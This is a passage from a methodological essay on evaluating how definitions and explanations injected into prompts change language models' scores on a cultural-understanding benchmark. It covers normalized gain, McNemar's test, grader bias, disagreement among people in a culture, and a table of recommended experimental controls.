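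*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that the kind of filler matters more than the amount when a model has to find a fact in a long text. Up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, while statements in the same format as the fact, some of which contradicted it, reduced it from nearly 100% to between 11% and 21%. On exam questions, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. Liu recommends a control with visible neutral text. Blank space is a poor substitute because it lowered the exam score much more than neutral text did.

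A paragraph about *yuan* is far shorter than any of these inputs, so length alone probably explains little of the gain on SAGE, though a small model may be less robust.

Wording is a bigger concern. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested three prompts that worded the same demographic information differently, and scores differed by up to 13.3 points. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models and also found that the effect of adding a demographic profile depended heavily on the prompt's phrasing and the model. One definition per concept is therefore a weak basis for comparing models. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, include two phrasings of every prompt template for this reason, and evaluators could likewise write two versions of each definition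 and explanation.

The background information should also stay in the same place across prompts. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a model gave varied answers when it was told a person's nationality in a separate prompt before the task, but gave a single answer every time when the same information was in the task prompt or an uploaded file.

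### Ceiling effects and the normalized gain

Because a model that starts high has little room to improve, evaluators can divide its gain by that room. The result is the normalized gain:

> normalized gain = (strong − zero) / (1 − zero)

If no item goes from right to wrong, this is the share of the original errors that the explanation fixes. For the Chinese items in SAGE, the results are:

| Model | Zero | Strong | Gain | Normalized gain |
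|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Qwen3-14B's raw gain is 0.16 larger than GPT-4o's, but their normalized gains are almost equal. Qwen2.5-14B has the second-largest raw gain but the fifth-largest normalized gain.

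Arif and colleagues' results show a similar effect for different kinds of question. Naming the country raised Qwen's score by 22.6 points when it wrote its own advice and by 11.4 points when it chose between two actions. But Qwen had less room to improve on the two-option questions, where it started at 75.9%, compared with 51.9% on the open ones. Its normalized gain is 0.47 for both. For Llama and Gemma, normalization narrows the difference between the formats but doesn't remove it.

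Normalization also makes a standard correction for guessing unnecessary. If the chance of guessing right, *g*, is the same before and after injection, the correction divides both the gain and the remaining room by 1 − *g*, so their ratio doesn't change.

Unreadable answers still distort the normalized gain. Suppose a model that should score 0.80 at zero injection gets 0.40 because the scoring procedure can't parse half of its answers. If it scores 0.90 with the explanation, its normalized gain is 0.83 instead of 0.50. The measure is also unstable when the starting score is near the top of the scale. For a model that starts at 0.90, a change of 0.01 in the strong score changes the normalized gain by 0.10.

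A maximum of 1 is not always realistic either. If informed people reach only 0.95 because some answer keys are doubtful, 0.95 should replace the 1 in the formula.

### Grading open answers

Open answers leave more room for improvement, but they are harder to score consistently. In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury warn that generating an answer is inherently harder than choosing one, so it is hard to tell whether a poor score comes from cultural bias or from the task. When given only the country, the models Arif and colleagues tested chose the right action 76% to 87% of the time but gave the right advice only 58% to 75% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report each format separately. Guo and colleagues instead average three formats together.

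In SAGE, experts score short answers from 0 to 100 against a rubric, but Guo and colleagues don't say whether these experts knew which prompt the model had received. A grader who knows that an answer came from strong injection may expect it to be better. Arif and colleagues used automatic judges that had no information about the condition. Human raters agreed with 96% of the judges' decisions to accept an answer, so the judges rarely accepted answers they should have rejected.

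Hiding the prompt from graders doesn't fully solve the problem, because an answer may repeat phrases from the prompt's explanation. If the rubric was written from the same notes as the explanation, a model can earn points by copying those phrases. Graders could instead reward only what the answer says about the scenario, such as why Mei smiles as she hands Javier his books.

A language model used as a grader may also favor one group's point of view. Schäfer and colleagues found that when they specified no demographic details, GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were 0.14 to 0.22 points closer to White raters' than to Black raters' on a five-point scale. This small difference could matter when an answer is barely acceptable or barely unacceptable. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tests 23 models for such defaults by comparing their ratings with each demographic group's.

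### When people in the culture disagree

Some items have no single right answer. Arif and colleagues treat the norms in their test set as preferences rather than universal truths, because people within a country differ. The *yuan* item has the same problem, since some Chinese readers might choose option A.

Suppose 60% of Chinese readers choose B, 30% choose A and 10% choose something else. At zero injection, a model puts 40% of its probability on B, 50% on A and 10% on the rest, so its top answer is A and the item counts as wrong. With the explanation in the prompt, it puts 98% on B and 1% on A. The item now counts as right, but the model's probabilities are further from the readers' choices. Matching those choices would require shifting 20% of its probability at zero injection and 38% with the explanation.

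Beck and colleagues account for disagreement among people by scoring models in two ways. They measure accuracy by comparing a model's top answer with the majority's choice, and they also compare its full set of probabilities with the distribution of people's answers. Graded injection could use both measures. Accuracy is enough when nearly everyone agrees, but an evaluator needs the second measure to detect whether an explanation has made a model too certain.

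Native speakers can also help test the explanations. One group would answer the items without any background, and another would read the explanation first. If the two groups' answers differ substantially, the explanation contains more than what people in the culture already know. It may reflect one expert's interpretation, and a model that adopts this interpretation hasn't necessarily become better at understanding the culture.

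### Following each item

Two models can have the same average gain for very different reasons. In this invented example, both improve from 80 right answers out of 200 to 100:

| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 | +20 | 20.0 |
| Model B | 50 | 30 | +20 | 5.0 |

The explanation helps Model A on 20 items and causes no new errors. Model B originally answers 80 items correctly but gets 30 of them wrong after reading the explanation. An evaluator who reports only the averages would miss this difference.

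McNemar's test, which Liu uses to compare exam scores with and without filler, takes account of these changes. It ignores items whose result stays the same. If the added text made no difference, the remaining items should be about as likely to change in one direction as in the other. With *b* items going from wrong to right and *c* going from right to wrong, the statistic is:

> (b − c)² / (b + c)

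A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Both models' values exceed this threshold, but the evidence is much stronger for Model A. A test that compared only the totals of 80 and 100 would give both models the same result.

Answers that change from right to wrong under stronger injection can reveal problems with the test. The explanation may contain an error, describe a typical use that doesn't fit the scenario, or conflict with a doubtful answer key. The model may also have guessed correctly the first time. LLaMA3-8B's average in Chinese falls by 0.03 between weak and strong injection. This could mean that 3% of its answers became wrong and none became right, or that 23% became wrong and 20% became right. The second case would suggest that its answers are unstable or that many of the explanations are confusing.

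McNemar's test assumes that items are independent, but SAGE has about 22 items per concept, and one poor explanation could affect all the items for its concept. Evaluators can draw one item from each concept or, as Beck and colleagues do, use a statistical model that accounts for related items. Even a very significant result shows only that the text changed the answers and doesn't explain why it did.

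### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 items, each about a different concept. The model gets 80 right at zero injection, 50 more with a definition, and another 40 with a detailed explanation. The other 30 stay wrong, and no item goes from right to wrong. The scores at the three levels are 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85, and the normalized gain is 0.75.

The evaluator also gives the model a knowledge check on each concept. Combining the results gives a first diagnosis of the 120 items that the model got wrong at zero injection:

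| When the item becomes right | Passes the knowledge check | Fails the knowledge check |
|---|---|---|
| With the definition (50) | 30: stored but not activated | 20: missing |
| With the explanation (40) | 10: misapplied | 30: missing |
| Never (30) | 15: misapplied | 15: missing and also misapplied |

The 10 items in the middle row count as misapplied because the model knew the concept and the definition named it, but the model answered correctly only after getting an explanation that included some of the interpretation. The last 15 count as both unknown and misapplied because the model didn't know the concept beforehand and couldn't use it after reading about it. Some of the 30 items that stay wrong may have bad answer keys.

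Now suppose the evaluator replaces the true explanation with a false one for the 40 items in the middle row, and 25 answers flip from right to wrong. On the other 15, the model still answers correctly even though the prompt contradicts the answer. It probably used stored knowledge, which the longer text activated even though that text was false. These 15 items therefore move to "stored but not activated". Only 10 of the 40 items had passed the knowledge check, so at least 5 of these 15 had failed it, and the check must have missed some knowledge.

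For the 25 that flipped, the model took its answer from the text. If it had failed the check, missing knowledge is still the best explanation. If it had passed, it had some knowledge of the concept but couldn't use it to resist the false text, so misapplication remains plausible. Without knowing which items flipped, the evaluator can say only that between 0 and 10 of the 25 had passed the check. The diagnosis changes as follows:

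| Cause of the error | First diagnosis | After the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored but not activated | 30 | 45 |
| Missing | 50 | 35 to 45 |
| Misapplied | 25 | 15 to 25 |
| Missing and also misapplied | 15 | 15 |

Matching the two results item by item would remove these ranges, but not the uncertainty about the knowledge check. The model passes the check on 55 of the 120 items, which suggests it has stored 46% of these concepts. On a paired check like the one in *CultureForest*, random guesses pass a quarter of the time, so 55 passes could come from about 33 stored concepts and 22 lucky guesses. If guesses never succeed but the check misses a quarter of what the model has stored, the model has stored about 73 concepts.

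The share of errors on concepts the model had stored could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 61%. Sampling error adds about 9 points in each direction. These data can rule out the claims that nearly all or nearly none of the errors come from missing knowledge, but they can't give exact shares for each cause.

### Recommended conditions

A full test would include the three injection levels and the following controls:

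| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with the options in a different order | Random changes and lucky guesses | Stable errors caused by a bad item |
| Separate counts of unreadable answers and refusals | Gains from better formatting | Whether the model could have answered |
| Placebo text | Gains from adding any text | Whether relevant text taught or reminded the model |
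| Two wordings of each definition and explanation | Results that depend on one phrasing | Errors shared by both versions |
| Name only, and invented concepts | Teaching as the source of a name-only gain; overestimates of what one sentence can teach | Whether the model knows a concept that its name fails to activate |
| Explanation without the scenario | Direct answer leakage | Whether the explanation does part of the interpreting |
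| False explanation | Reliance on the text alone, where the answer stays right | Why a model that lacks the concept follows the text |
| Knowledge check with paired statements | A habit of always agreeing or disagreeing | Lucky guesses and knowledge the check misses |
| Native speakers' answers, with and without the explanation | Bad keys and explanations that push one interpretation | Which answer is right when people disagree |
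| All of these together | Most errors of measurement | Whether a concept that no reminder brings up is missing or only hard to reach, and whether a remaining error is misapplication or a defensible reading |
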